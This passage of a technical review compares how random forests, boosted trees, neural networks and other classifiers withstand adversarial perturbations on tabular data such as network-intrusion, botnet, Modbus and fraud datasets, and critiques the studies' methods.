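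Haroon summarises an earlier test on denial-of-service records, in which researchers trained classifiers on examples from three attacks and tested them on a fourth. AUC fell by 4% on average on NSL-KDD and by 18% on CICIDS2017, compared with 13% and 40% without the extra training. The random forest's AUC fell least, by 0.1% on each dataset. That result is more encouraging than one from a test on an attack used in training, but all four attacks used gradients from a neural network, so none was designed to exploit the forest's own weak points.

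### Water treatment

Research on water treatment has not yet compared trees with other models. In *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025) used FGSM and JSMA against logistic regression and neural networks, and corrupted the training labels of a support vector machine, but included no trees.

Mustafa and colleagues used JSMA examples as training data instead of as an attack, to test whether a detector could learn to spot real attacks from altered versions of them. They altered recorded attacks on a test plant and added 112,480 of the results to data from normal operation. They then trained a CART tree, a random forest and a boosted tree ensemble on the combined data and tested them on the original recordings.

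The reported accuracy was as high as 95%, but 88% of the test records were normal, so a model could reach 88% without detecting any attacks. The random forest did this, labelling all 53,900 attack records as normal. The boosted ensemble detected 34,060 of them in its best run, and the CART tree detected 31,973 in its best run and 46 in its worst. The forest was the only model here that learned nothing useful from the JSMA examples, although forests lead in many of the transfer comparisons.

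### Why surviving a transfer attack proves little

A transfer attack tries only one or a few altered versions of each input, so it can easily miss a perturbation that would work. Suppose a classifier gets 100 inputs right, and transferred perturbations of size r fool it on 15 of them. Its robust accuracy on these inputs at size r is then at most 85%. It could be zero, since each of the other 85 inputs may have a successful perturbation that the attack didn't try.

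The small tree at the start of this section shows how loose the limit can be. JSMA raised x₃ by 0.30 without changing the tree's label, but raising x₁ by just over 0.04 changes it.

The limit is also looser for some targets than for others, so a classifier that withstands more transferred examples than another may be more robust or just less like the surrogate. On UNSW-NB15, Pacheco and Sun's forest lost one point of accuracy to examples crafted with JSMA. In the direct black-box tests of *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Square Attack reduced a forest's average accuracy on the same dataset to 0.184. The figures are not directly comparable because the two studies scaled the features differently and allowed different perturbations, but a one-point loss under transfer clearly doesn't guarantee much robustness.

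Neural networks can also appear more robust than they are. In the main digit experiment, the deep network misclassified at most 38.27% of any set of examples. But when Papernot and colleagues tested transfer between models of the same kind, they raised ε from 0.25 to 0.3 and adjusted the attack until it fooled each network on nearly all the images crafted for it.

A successful transfer is stronger evidence than a failed one, because a transferred perturbation that changes a correct label produces an adversarial example for the target model. The tree's high error rates on digits are therefore good evidence that it was fragile under perturbations of that size, but the deep network's low error rates are poor evidence that it was robust.

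Using several surrogates makes the test harder to pass, particularly if one is a forest trained on similar data. The measured accuracy is still an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, but a tighter one.

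## Perturbations limited to what an attacker can really change

A perturbed row of features can fool a classifier and still be useless to an attacker, because its values may not match any real file, loan application or network flow (a record summarising one connection between two machines). Attackers change the object itself, and the defender's software then computes the features from it.

An attacker cannot change some features at all. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, notes that a loan applicant can alter a self-reported income but not a date of birth or the age of an account. Other features are whole numbers or categories, for which a "small" change may have no clear meaning. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, give the example of a program's "write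 file" command. Replacing it with "read file" changes the operation, replacing it with a command that writes somewhere else changes the target, and either swap might break the program. Some features are also harder to change than others, whereas every pixel of an image is equally easy to alter.

The altered object must still serve the attacker's purpose. In a denial-of-service attack, for example, the attacker may flood a server with requests. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023) considers an attacker who raises the shortest gap between packets. Raising it above the longest gap makes the row impossible. A smaller increase keeps the row possible but may make the flood too slow to overload the server, in which case a classifier that labels the flow benign has made no mistake.

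### Packets, bytes and bytes per packet

Three common flow features must always agree: the number of packets, the total number of bytes, and the bytes per packet. Suppose a small tree uses two of them:

```
bytes per packet ≤ 110?  yes → malicious
                         no  → total bytes ≤ 1,050?  yes → benign

no  → malicious
```

A malicious flow has 10 packets and 1,000 bytes, so it has 100 bytes per packet. Ignoring packet headers, four versions of it compare as follows:

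| Version | Packets | Bytes | Bytes per packet | Possible? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | yes | malicious |
| Only bytes per packet raised | 10 | 1,000 | 111 | no | benign |
| 110 bytes added | 10 | 1,110 | 111 | yes | malicious |
| Same data in nine packets | 9 | 1,000 | 111.1 | yes | benign |

An attack that ignores how the features are related finds the second row and counts it as a success. Adding real bytes raises the average but also pushes the total past 1,050, so the flow lands in another leaf labelled malicious.

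The benign leaf box requires more than 110 bytes per packet and at most 1,050 bytes in total, so a real flow in it can have at most nine packets. An attacker who can only add packets and bytes to the original flow therefore cannot reach it. Under such limits, D changes are not always enough to flip the label in a tree of depth D.

### Two ways to build the limits into an attack

One way to keep perturbations realistic is to constrain the attack in feature space. The attack leaves fixed features alone, perturbs the others, and then repairs the row by rounding features that must be whole numbers, clipping values to their allowed ranges and recomputing dependent features. In *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attack on flow records changes only the duration and the packet and byte counts in each direction, then recalculates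 the features that depend on them. For an exact attack on a tree, a fixed feature rules out every leaf box that the input could enter only by changing that feature.

The other way, which researchers call a problem-space attack, is to alter the real object and run the normal feature software on the result. The resulting row certainly matches a real object, but the attacker can no longer change one feature at a time. Delaying a packet, for example, can change the flow's duration, its bytes per second and several statistics about the gaps between packets. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) credits Pierazzi and colleagues with the term "side-effect features" for these unintended changes. They also set out four conditions: the attacker must be able to make the change, and the result must keep its function, survive preprocessing and look plausible.

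According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, this framework explains why success rates in feature space systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve. Problem-space tests can underestimate it, because researchers usually try only a few kinds of alteration and a real attacker may know others.

### Why the limits affect trees unevenly

How much these limits improve a tree's robustness depends on which features the tree tests, especially near the root. In the earlier two-feature tree, which gives label A if x₁ ≤ 0.50 and x₂ ≤ 0.30 and B otherwise, the point (0.46, 0.20) has an L∞ radius of 0.04. The radius rises to 0.10 if the attacker cannot change x₁, but stays at 0.04 if the attacker cannot change x₂.

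Some inputs are completely protected if the attacker cannot change one particular feature. For example, the point (0.70, 0.10) gets label B at the root because x₁ is above 0.50. If x₁ is fixed, no change to x₂ can affect the label.

A linear model's robustness usually increases more gradually as features are fixed. The earlier linear model, with weights of 6, 3 and −2, gave an input a score of 0.66, and the input's L∞ radius was 0.060. If the attacker cannot change the feature with the largest weight, the radius rises to 0.66 / 5 = 0.132, but the attacker can still change the label using the other two features. When a neural network combines many features, an attacker may similarly be able to compensate for a fixed feature by changing others.

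Training chooses the test at a tree's root regardless of who controls the feature. A tree that first tests a server's reply may be very hard to evade, while one that first tests how much data the attacker sends may get no protection from the features the attacker cannot change. In a forest that decides by majority vote, those features guarantee protection only if they keep more than half of the trees voting correctly.

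### When the attacker controls about half the features

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) compared two tree ensembles with two neural networks on a corrected version of the CIC-IDS2017 traffic data. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, mainly those that depend on what the attacker's machine sends and when. Statistics about the server's replies and the protocol flags stayed fixed. Each detector's cut-off allowed false alarms on about 1% of benign flows.

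Zaro measured perturbations in L∞ on a logarithmic scale. A perturbation of 0.2 multiplies a typical feature by up to about 1.9, and one of 0.5 by up to about 5. The lowest detection rates that the searches found were:

| Detector | No attack | Up to 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 18.7% |
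| Transformer for tabular data | 99.9% | 94.6% | 66.7% |

All four faced a black-box search that changes one feature at a time and keeps any change that lowers the detector's score. The ensembles also faced a search that uses their thresholds, and the networks faced white-box gradient attacks.

Zaro also ran the exact integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues on up to 200 flows from each family of attacks. At a perturbation of 0.5, the program proved that at least 98.8% of these flows could not evade the forest and at least 99.3% could not evade XGBoost, so a weak search does not explain the ensembles' results.

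Zaro suggests that the ensembles held up because many of their splits use features the attacker could not change, but did not check this. Rerunning the exact search with those features unlocked would test the explanation directly. The limits and the data clearly matter, since *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found the opposite order with FGSM perturbations. A perturbation of 0.01 cut a random forest's accuracy from 99.98% to 26.8%, while the accuracy of two neural networks declined gradually.

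Between 74% and 93% of the perturbed flows Zaro first generated were impossible because they broke a relation between features, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration. Zaro therefore repeated most of the attacks, recomputing the dependent features after every step. With a perturbation of 0.5, this changed the convolutional network's detection rate from 18.7% to 20.7% and the transformer's from 66.7% to 65.6%, so the impossible flows had not exaggerated the attack's success here. However, the recomputation covered only eight relations and cannot guarantee that matching packets exist.

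The ensembles' robustness also applies only to altered versions of attacks they were trained on. When Zaro left a family of attacks out of training, the forest detected on average 76% of that family's flows and XGBoost only 40%.

### Botnet detectors built on random forests

Forests did much worse in research on botnets, which are networks of infected machines that take orders from a control server. *Evading botnet detectors based on flows and random forest with adversarial samples* (Apruzzese and Colajanni, 2018) showed that slight, targeted changes to a bot's traffic could let it evade a random forest.

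Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues followed this with a larger test in *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), using CTU-13, traffic recorded at a university in Prague. They trained a separate forest for each of six botnet families, with 20 features per flow and 20 benign flows for every malicious one. They increased up to four features of the malicious test flows: duration, outgoing bytes, incoming bytes and total packets. After each change, they recalculated the features that depend on these four, such as bytes per second.

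There are 15 ways to choose one or more of the four features. With nine sizes of increase and six botnet families, this gave 15 × 9 × 6 = 810 altered datasets. The smallest increase was one second, one byte or one packet, and the largest was 120 seconds, 1,024 bytes or 100 packets.

On average, the forests' recall fell from 0.968 to 0.257. Average recall for each size of increase ranged from 0.45 down to 0.11, and was lowest for the largest increases. Changing several features together also tended to reduce recall more than changing one.

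This result may differ from Zaro's because of what the attacker controls. A botnet's operator runs both the infected machine and the control server, so the operator can change incoming bytes as easily as outgoing ones. The four altered features and those computed from them make up nine of the 20, including every feature that measures the amount or rate of traffic. Training the forest without the four altered features lowered its F1 score on ordinary traffic from 0.973 to 0.873.

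Apruzzese and colleagues applied the same fixed increases to every flow and did not search for the change that would most reduce a particular forest's recall, so the low recall is not a worst case. They also attacked only forests, so their results cannot be used to rank forests against other kinds of model. Geiginger and Zseby (2024), in *Evading Botnet Detection*, also altered selected flow features, but trained a support vector machine as well as a random forest. Their work shows that such evasion is not limited to forests.

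### Perturbations modelled on recorded traffic

Writing down every relation between features by hand is laborious. *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) proposed A2PM, a method that learns limits from the data instead. For each class of attack, it records the range of values each feature takes and which values occur together, then uses these records to constrain the perturbations. The paper tested it on a random forest and a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network.

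The 2023 study by Vitorino and colleagues used A2PM to attack four tree-based detectors: a random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM (another system for boosted trees) and an isolation forest, which looks for unusual records without using labels. The data came from Bot-IoT and IoT-23, another collection of traffic from connected devices. The attack had access only to the predicted labels and made at most 30 attempts on each malicious flow. The researchers measured accuracy on malicious flows alone because the attack left benign flows unchanged.

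When the detectors only had to separate malicious from benign traffic, all four scored over 99% on IoT-23 before the attack. The attack reduced XGBoost's score the most, to 68%. On Bot-IoT, LightGBM's score fell to 26% and the isolation forest's to 34%, although the isolation forest had scored below 85% before the attack. The random forest's score fell the least in this task.

When the detectors had to name the type of attack, the results depended on what counted as a success for the attacker:

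| Data | Detector | Accuracy when any wrong label counts | Accuracy when only "benign" counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoT-23 | LightGBM | 32.1% | 57.8% |
| Bot-IoT | Random forest | about 65% | 87.5% |
| Bot-IoT | XGBoost | about 65% | 97.1% |

The last column matters more to an attacker trying to avoid detection, because a flow labeled as the wrong type of attack still raises an alarm. By that measure, XGBoost did better than the random forest on Bot-IoT, although the simpler task would suggest the opposite.

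Limits learned from recorded traffic only approximate the real ones. A row can stay within the recorded ranges even though no sequence of packets could produce it, and an attacker may be able to produce traffic unlike anything in the recordings.

### Altering the packets themselves

Galli, Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues, in *Evading ML Network Intrusion Detection Systems for Modbus TCP with Problem-Space Perturbations*, avoided this problem by altering recorded packets. Industrial control systems use the Modbus protocol to read and set equipment. The data came from a simulated electrical substation in which the attacker controlled one of three machines: a device outside the industrial network, an operator's console inside it, or a field device that reports measurements.

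For each position, the researchers trained a decision tree, a random forest of 100 trees and a histogram gradient boosting model, a form of boosted trees that groups feature values into bins before choosing thresholds. Each training set had 800,000 benign flows and 40,000 malicious ones. The researchers removed addresses and port numbers so that the models could not memorise which machine was malicious.

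The researchers delayed the malicious packets, padded them with filler bytes, or did both. They kept the packets in order and within the protocol's rules, then recomputed the flow features from the altered traffic. The attacker in this study knows that a detector exists but cannot see its features, settings or outputs, so the changes were not tailored to any model.

The table gives the share of malicious flows detected. "Full delay" moves each packet close to the next one in the recording.

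| Attacker's machine | Model | No change | Random delay | Full delay | Half the packets padded | All padded | Full delay, all padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside device | Tree | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.372 | 0.270 | 0.235 |
| Outside device | Forest | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.410 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Outside device | Boosting | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.520 | 0.339 | 0.247 |
| Console | Tree | 0.844 | 0.292 | 0.271 | 0.645 | 0.690 | 0.779 |
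| Console | Forest | 0.830 | 0.247 | 0.216 | 0.702 | 0.786 | 0.823 |
| Console | Boosting | 0.781 | 0.208 | 0.183 | 0.362 | 0.418 | 0.196 |
| Field device | Tree | 0.905 | 0.256 | 0.020 | 0.409 | 0.108 | 0.619 |
| Field device | Forest | 0.921 | 0.163 | 0.012 | 0.368 | 0.034 | 0.273 |
| Field device | Boosting | 0.948 | 0.158 | 0.000 | 0.357 | 0.000 | 0.348 |

Before the attack, the three models had similar average detection rates, from 0.91 to 0.92. Under attack, the single tree did best, with an average of 0.46, compared with 0.40 for the forest and 0.36 for boosting. Detection fell below 0.5 in 31 of the 45 attacked cases (9 of 15 for the tree, 10 of 15 for the forest and 12 of 15 for boosting).

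Counting only the most damaging alteration for each model and machine changes the ranking. The average is then 0.18 for the tree, 0.14 for boosting and 0.08 for the forest. An attacker who cannot see the detector's outputs would not know which alteration to choose, but a defender planning for the worst case should use these lower figures. They are still upper bounds on the worst case, because the study tried only five alterations.

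In some cases, the attacker's position mattered more than the type of model. Delays had almost no effect when the attacker used the outside device. Galli and colleagues suggest that this is because traffic crossing between networks already varies in its timing. When the attacker was inside the network, the same delays hid most of the malicious flows.

Making both changes was sometimes less effective than making one. On the console, full delay alone cut the tree's detection rate to 0.271, but adding padding raised it to 0.779. Delay lowers a flow's bytes per second and padding raises it, so the two changes may have partly cancelled out or moved flows into a different malicious leaf box.

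### Credit card fraud: a forest and a neural network

All three Modbus detectors were tree-based, but *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) compared a random forest with a neural network under the same constrained attack on payment data. It divided the features into those the fraudster chooses, such as the amount, those the fraudster knows but cannot change, and those the fraudster can neither see nor change. The last group can include summaries of earlier transactions on the same card or at the same payment terminal.

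The fraudster submits one transaction at a time and learns only whether the system accepts it. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses this feedback to adjust the values it tries next. Lunghi and colleagues compared it with mimicry, which draws values that resemble those of genuine transactions and does not learn from rejections. A separate set of rules rejected any transaction with extreme values.

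Without an attack, the forest missed 18% of frauds in the simulated payments and the network missed 19%. The table gives the share of fraudulent transactions that got through. The figures for the learning attack are averages over 4,000 attempts, and those for mimicry are for its best version in each setting.

| Features the fraudster cannot see or change | Forest, mimicry | Forest, learning | Network, mimicry | Network, learning |
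|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Terminal history | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Card history | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Both histories | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.97 |

When the attacker could not change either history, the learning attack succeeded 28% of the time against the forest and 97% of the time against the network. The forest may rely so heavily on the histories that changing the other features rarely changes its classification, while the network accepts almost any fraud with the right combination of amount and other details. The mimicry attack showed little of this difference, succeeding 26% of the time against the forest and 33% against the network.

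The pattern was similar on a set of real card payments from 2013. When the fraudster controlled every feature, the learning attack succeeded 91% of the time against the forest and 93% against the network. When the fraudster controlled only a quarter of the features, the rates were 64% to 69% for the forest and 96% for the network. The features in this dataset are anonymous, so Lunghi and colleagues chose at random which ones the fraudster controlled.

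This experiment does not measure a robustness radius, because the fraudster has no original transaction to stay close to and can choose any value the rules allow. The forest's lead may also be partly due to the learning attack's incomplete search. When the fraudster controlled every feature, simple mimicry beat the learning attack against the forest by 86% to 75%, so the learning attack missed frauds that the forest would have accepted. An exact search over the features the fraudster controls, like the one Zaro ran on network traffic, could show how many frauds the learning attack missed when both histories were fixed.

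## Trees and other classifiers measured across datasets

To rank classifiers fairly, researchers would need to attack all of them on the same inputs, with the same distance metric and equally strong attacks. Comparisons across several classifier families meet only some of these conditions. Their rankings differ, partly because of the data and partly because of how the researchers measured robustness.

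### Handwritten digits in four distances

Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven ordinary models and the boosted ensemble they had hardened against L0 attacks to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. They used 11,876 images for training and 1,990 for testing, each with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. For each of 100 test images that all the models labelled correctly, they looked for the smallest perturbation under L0, L1, L2 and L∞ that would change each model's prediction.

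| Model | Main settings | Test error | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L1-regularised | | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression, L2-regularised | | 1.5% | exact |
| Boosted trees | 1,000 trees, depth 4 | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest | 80 trees, depth up to 22 | 0.20% | exact |
| Convex polytope machine | 30 linear scores per digit | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network | hidden layers of 60, 60 and 30 units | 0.25% | best effort |
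| RBF support vector machine | γ = 0.04 | 0.25% | best effort |
| Hardened boosted trees | 1,000 trees, depth 6 | 0.20% | best effort |

The convex polytope machine computes 30 linear scores for each digit and picks the digit whose highest score is larger. Its decision boundary is made of flat pieces, like a ReLU network's.

The ordinary boosted trees and the random forest were the least robust under every distance measure, and tiny L1 or L2 changes fooled them. The support vector machine appeared to be the hardest of the ordinary models to fool. The neural network and the polytope machine had very similar scores.

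Ordinary accuracy does not explain the trees' robustness ranking. The six non-linear models were practically tied on accuracy, since an error of 0.20% is four test images and an error of 0.25% is five. The linear models got about 30 images wrong but were still harder to fool than the boosted trees and the forest.

The attacks were not equally strong, though. A solver found the smallest perturbation for the linear models, the polytope machine and the two ordinary tree ensembles. It could not handle the neural network or the support vector machine, so the researchers attacked those with projected gradient descent in L1, L2 and L∞, and with a search that changes one pixel at a time in L0. The figures for these two models are therefore only upper bounds on the smallest perturbation.

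The results therefore do not prove that the support vector machine is the most robust classifier, or even that it is more robust than the trees. The evidence that the trees are less robust than the linear models and the polytope machine is stronger, because the attacks on all of these models were exact. The comparison with the polytope machine matters most, since it shows that a non-linear model can be as accurate as the forest and harder to fool.

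The solver also did not finish on the hardened trees within the hour per image that Kantchelian and colleagues allowed, so they kept the best perturbation it had found. In L0 the hardened trees scored higher than the support vector machine, but both scores are upper bounds, so the true order could be reversed. The earlier finding that the hardened trees do worse than the ordinary boosted trees in the other three distances still holds, because the upper bounds for the hardened trees are below the exact figures for the ordinary ones.

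The benchmark covers one task, which Kantchelian and colleagues chose partly because each pixel can vary independently of the others. That independence is convenient for a test, but most tabular data lacks it. The researchers also tuned every model to minimise its error on the test images. Other settings with nearly the same error might have given different radii.

### Trees against nearest neighbours

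Yang and colleagues compared trees with nearest neighbours, which the digit benchmark did not include, on nine two-class datasets. They measured perturbations only in L∞. They limited every tree, including those in the forest, to a depth of five, and reduced the images of clothing and digits to 25 features, each a weighted sum of pixels. They attacked each classifier on 100 test inputs that it labelled correctly.

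The table gives average perturbations. The figures for 1-NN and the single tree come from exact attacks. The figures for 3-NN and the forest are upper bounds, each the lowest average that any attack achieved.

| Data | Features | 1-NN, exact | Tree, exact | 3-NN, at most | Forest, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 14 | 0.151 | 0.070 | 0.278 | 0.364 |
| Breast cancer | 10 | 0.137 | 0.255 | 0.204 | 0.383 |
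| Forest cover | 54 | 0.066 | 0.051 | 0.108 | 0.214 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.078 | 0.181 |
| Clothing, classes 0 and 6 | 25 | 0.029 | 0.079 | 0.051 | 0.188 |
| Clothing, classes 3 and 5 | 25 | 0.075 | 0.115 | 0.094 | 0.188 |
| Fourclass | 2 | 0.090 | 0.137 | 0.096 | 0.133 |
| Halfmoon | 2 | 0.058 | 0.085 | 0.096 | 0.149 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 25 | 0.070 | 0.123 | 0.097 | 0.250 |

The single tree has a larger average radius than 1-NN on seven of the nine datasets, all except Australian credit and forest cover, and a larger one than 3-NN on at least six. The attack on 3-NN is inexact, but a better attack could only lower the 3-NN figures, so this result would still hold.

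The inexact attack weakens the evidence that the forest is more robust than the single tree. The forest's figures are higher on eight datasets, often by a factor of two or more, but a better attack might shrink or reverse any of these differences. Even combining the two attacks that Yang and colleagues used on the forest, and keeping the smaller perturbation for each input, could lower the averages. Fourclass is the only dataset where a better attack could not change the order, because the forest's upper bound of 0.133 is already below the tree's 0.137. That difference is too small to mean much with 100 inputs, particularly as each classifier had its own sample.

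These digit results are not comparable with those of Kantchelian and colleagues, because changing a weighted sum of pixels by 0.1 is different from changing a single pixel by 0.1. A tree that tests weighted sums is also a different kind of classifier from one that tests single pixels, because its boundaries are slanted in the original image space.

### Twenty-seven small datasets

In *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information*, Hazard, Resnick and colleagues (2026) compared six classifiers on 27 tabular datasets. One of the six was the Howso Engine, a product of their employer, Howso Incorporated. Like k-NN, the engine labels a new case by looking up similar stored cases.

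They adapted the region-based attack of Yang and colleagues. As they describe it, the attack takes the K training cases most similar to the input and keeps the perturbation inside the convex region that those cases define, so that the altered input stays plausible. They ran a narrower version with K = 1 and a wider one with K = 3. The table gives average accuracy:

| Model | No attack | Wider attack (K = 3) | Narrower attack (K = 1) |
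|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.684 | 0.742 |
| XGBoost | 0.834 | 0.633 | 0.691 |
| LightGBM | 0.835 | 0.619 | 0.717 |
| Howso | 0.819 | 0.596 | 0.737 |
| Decision tree | 0.783 | 0.564 | 0.641 |
| k-NN | 0.796 | 0.436 | 0.757 |

Logistic regression had one of the lowest accuracies before the attacks. Under both attacks, it kept more of its accuracy than any tree-based model, and the single tree was the worst of the tree-based models. The company's product ranked fourth under the wider attack and third under the narrower one.

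k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) went from last place to first when the attack changed. The design of the attack may explain this. A perturbation that stays close to one training case tends to keep the same nearest neighbours, so k-NN gives the same label. A perturbation within a region that includes three training cases can move the input closer to neighbours of another class.

The K = 1 attack that Hazard and colleagues label "exact" cannot be finding the smallest perturbation that fools each model. An exact attack does at least as much damage as any other attack of the same size, yet the K = 1 attack left the single tree with an accuracy of 0.641, while the supposedly approximate K = 3 attack left it with 0.564. At most, the K = 1 attack is exact within its own small region. On one dataset it raised the Howso Engine's accuracy from 0.661 to 0.677 by turning a wrong answer into a right one,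 whereas robust accuracy as defined earlier can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

The perturbations are also limited to a region around training cases, not to a fixed size in L∞ or another distance, so the losses cannot be converted into robustness radii.

The test sets range from 12 to 360 cases, and 14 of the 27 have fewer than 50. The averages give each dataset equal weight, so one case in the smallest test set counts as much as 30 in the largest. Hazard and colleagues also report medians, which are less sensitive to a few extreme datasets. Under the wider attack, the median loss was 0.067 for logistic regression, 0.167 for the single tree, 0.195 for XGBoost and 0.333 for k-NN. The single tree had a smaller median loss than XGBoost but a slightly larger average loss.

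### Tabular foundation models

None of these comparisons included tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL, the newest kind of tabular classifier. These models are transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, trained in advance on large numbers of artificial tables. The user gives the model the labelled training cases together with the new cases, and it labels the new ones without further training.

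Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked both of these, a random forest, XGBoost and five neural networks designed for tables. They used three datasets:

- Credit: loan requests, with 28 features and 9 constraints that link them
- Phishing: web addresses, with 63 features and 14 constraints
- Intensive care: hospital patients' survival, with 186 features and 31 constraints

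Their attack, CAA, has two stages. The first is a gradient attack that penalises broken constraints and repairs the record after each step. The second is a genetic search, which is run on the inputs the first stage failed on. It evolves altered records over 100 rounds, favouring those that lower the score of the right label, stay close to the original and break few constraints. The perturbation limit was 0.5 throughout.

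Djilani and colleagues call their measure robust accuracy, but it covers only inputs from the positive class, so it is recall. The table gives recall in per cent, before and after the attack:

| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| TabPFN, version 2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
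| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| STG (network) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| VIME (network) | 67.1 → 2.8 | 92.5 → 47.1 | 72.3 → 50.3 |
| TabTransformer (network) | 70.2 → 5.6 | 93.6 → 8.3 | 75.5 → 46.0 |
| RLN (network) | 68.1 → 0.0 | 94.4 → 10.6 | 77.5 → 60.9 |
| TabNet (network) | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |

On every dataset, the most robust model and the least robust model are both neural networks. STG, which learns to ignore some of the features, is the most robust each time. RLN retains no accuracy under attack on the credit data but ranks second on the intensive-care data. Because neural networks vary this much, comparing trees with a single one gives little evidence about neural networks in general.

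The forest ranks second on the credit and phishing data but eighth of nine on intensive care. Its poor result there began before the attack, when it already missed half of the positive cases. Yet on the same data it had the best Matthews correlation of the nine models, a measure that accounts for both kinds of error. So it was a good classifier that gave the positive label sparingly. Lowering its cut-off would have raised its recall, probably under attack as well, but also caused more false alarms.

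#### The forest's second place on the credit data

Trees have no gradient, so the attack on the random forest and XGBoost used only the genetic search, while the attack on the other seven models used both the gradient stage and the genetic search. This may favour the trees. On the credit data, the gradient stage alone cut RLN's recall from 68.1% to 0.2%.

Djilani and colleagues also tested the examples crafted on each model against all the others. On the credit data, examples crafted on VIME cut the forest's recall to 6.5% and those crafted on RLN cut it to 7.8%, while the direct attack on the forest, a genetic search, had cut it only to 27.5%. The genetic search therefore missed many perturbations that fool the forest, some of which the attacks on neural networks produced.

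On the credit data, the order changes when the classifiers are ranked by their lowest recall on any of the nine sets of examples. STG stays first with 52.6%, followed by XGBoost with 10.2%, TabPFN with 9.0%, TabICL with 8.8% and the forest, which drops from second place to fifth, with 6.5%. On the other two datasets, the forest's lowest recall comes from the direct attack, so its positions do not change. However, its lead over VIME on the phishing data is only about one percentage point, no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

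The scores in the table come from 100 rounds of search. On the phishing data, raising the number of rounds from 50 to 200 more than halved the recall of both foundation models, so a longer search might lower the other scores too.

They conclude that foundation models are generally more vulnerable than the best specialised models. The comparison with STG supports this, but the comparison with XGBoost shows no clear difference, since TabPFN is slightly less robust on two datasets and more robust on the phishing dataset.

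*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a more consistent lead for TabPFN over XGBoost. Across 49 datasets, TabPFN had the higher average score on clean data and in eight other conditions. Judging by their names, such as "boundary_poison" and "mono_cube", those conditions seem to involve poisoned training data and transformed features, not perturbations of single inputs. TabPFN's lead was 0.026 on clean data and between 0.014 and 0.046 in the other conditions, so most of it was already present on clean data.

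Other benchmarks of attacks on tabular data cannot easily include trees. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) ran five white-box attacks against four models on eleven datasets in *TabAttackBench*. They chose white-box attacks partly because most of the literature uses them. All the methods they describe, including FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, need a gradient, so they do not work directly on an ordinary tree or forest.

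### When the attack beats every model

A label-only attack avoids this difficulty because it works the same way on every model. Kazoom and colleagues used theirs on logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, CatBoost (another system for boosted trees), TabPFN and RoBERTa, a language model given the tables as text. They limited the attack to ten rounds of changes.

It succeeded so often that the results contain no ranking. On three of the five datasets, it fooled every model on 100% of inputs. On the other two, success rates ranged from about 95% to 100%:

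| Model | Forest cover | Credit card approval |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Decision tree | 97.6% | 95.7% |
| Random forest | 96.9% | 95.9% |
| XGBoost | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| CatBoost | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| TabPFN | 95.4% | 96.8% |

Perturbation sizes could still have distinguished the models, because one model may misclassify an input after a change of 0.01 and another only after a change of 0.5. Kazoom and colleagues do not report sizes by model. They report the average number of rounds, but it was ten for every model in the table.

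Some of the successful attacks may not be classifier errors, because changing the input can also change the correct label. One dataset gives the weights on the two sides of a balance and their distances from the centre, and the label records which way the balance tips. Changing a weight enough may tip the balance the other way, in which case the classifier's new label is correct. Another dataset consists of finished games of noughts and crosses, where changing one square can change who won.

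How robust a classifier appears on the credit card data also depends heavily on the attack. Kazoom and colleagues cite a 2021 black-box attack by Agarwal and Ratha that fooled a decision tree on 32% of inputs, the lowest rate among the nine models tested. The rate was 55% for nearest neighbours, 60% for logistic regression, 61% for a deep neural network, 68% for an RBF support vector machine and 86% for a linear one. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one on digits. The newer attack fooled a decision tree on 96% of inputs, so the tree may have appeared robust in 2021 because the earlier attack was weak.

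### Why the rankings disagree

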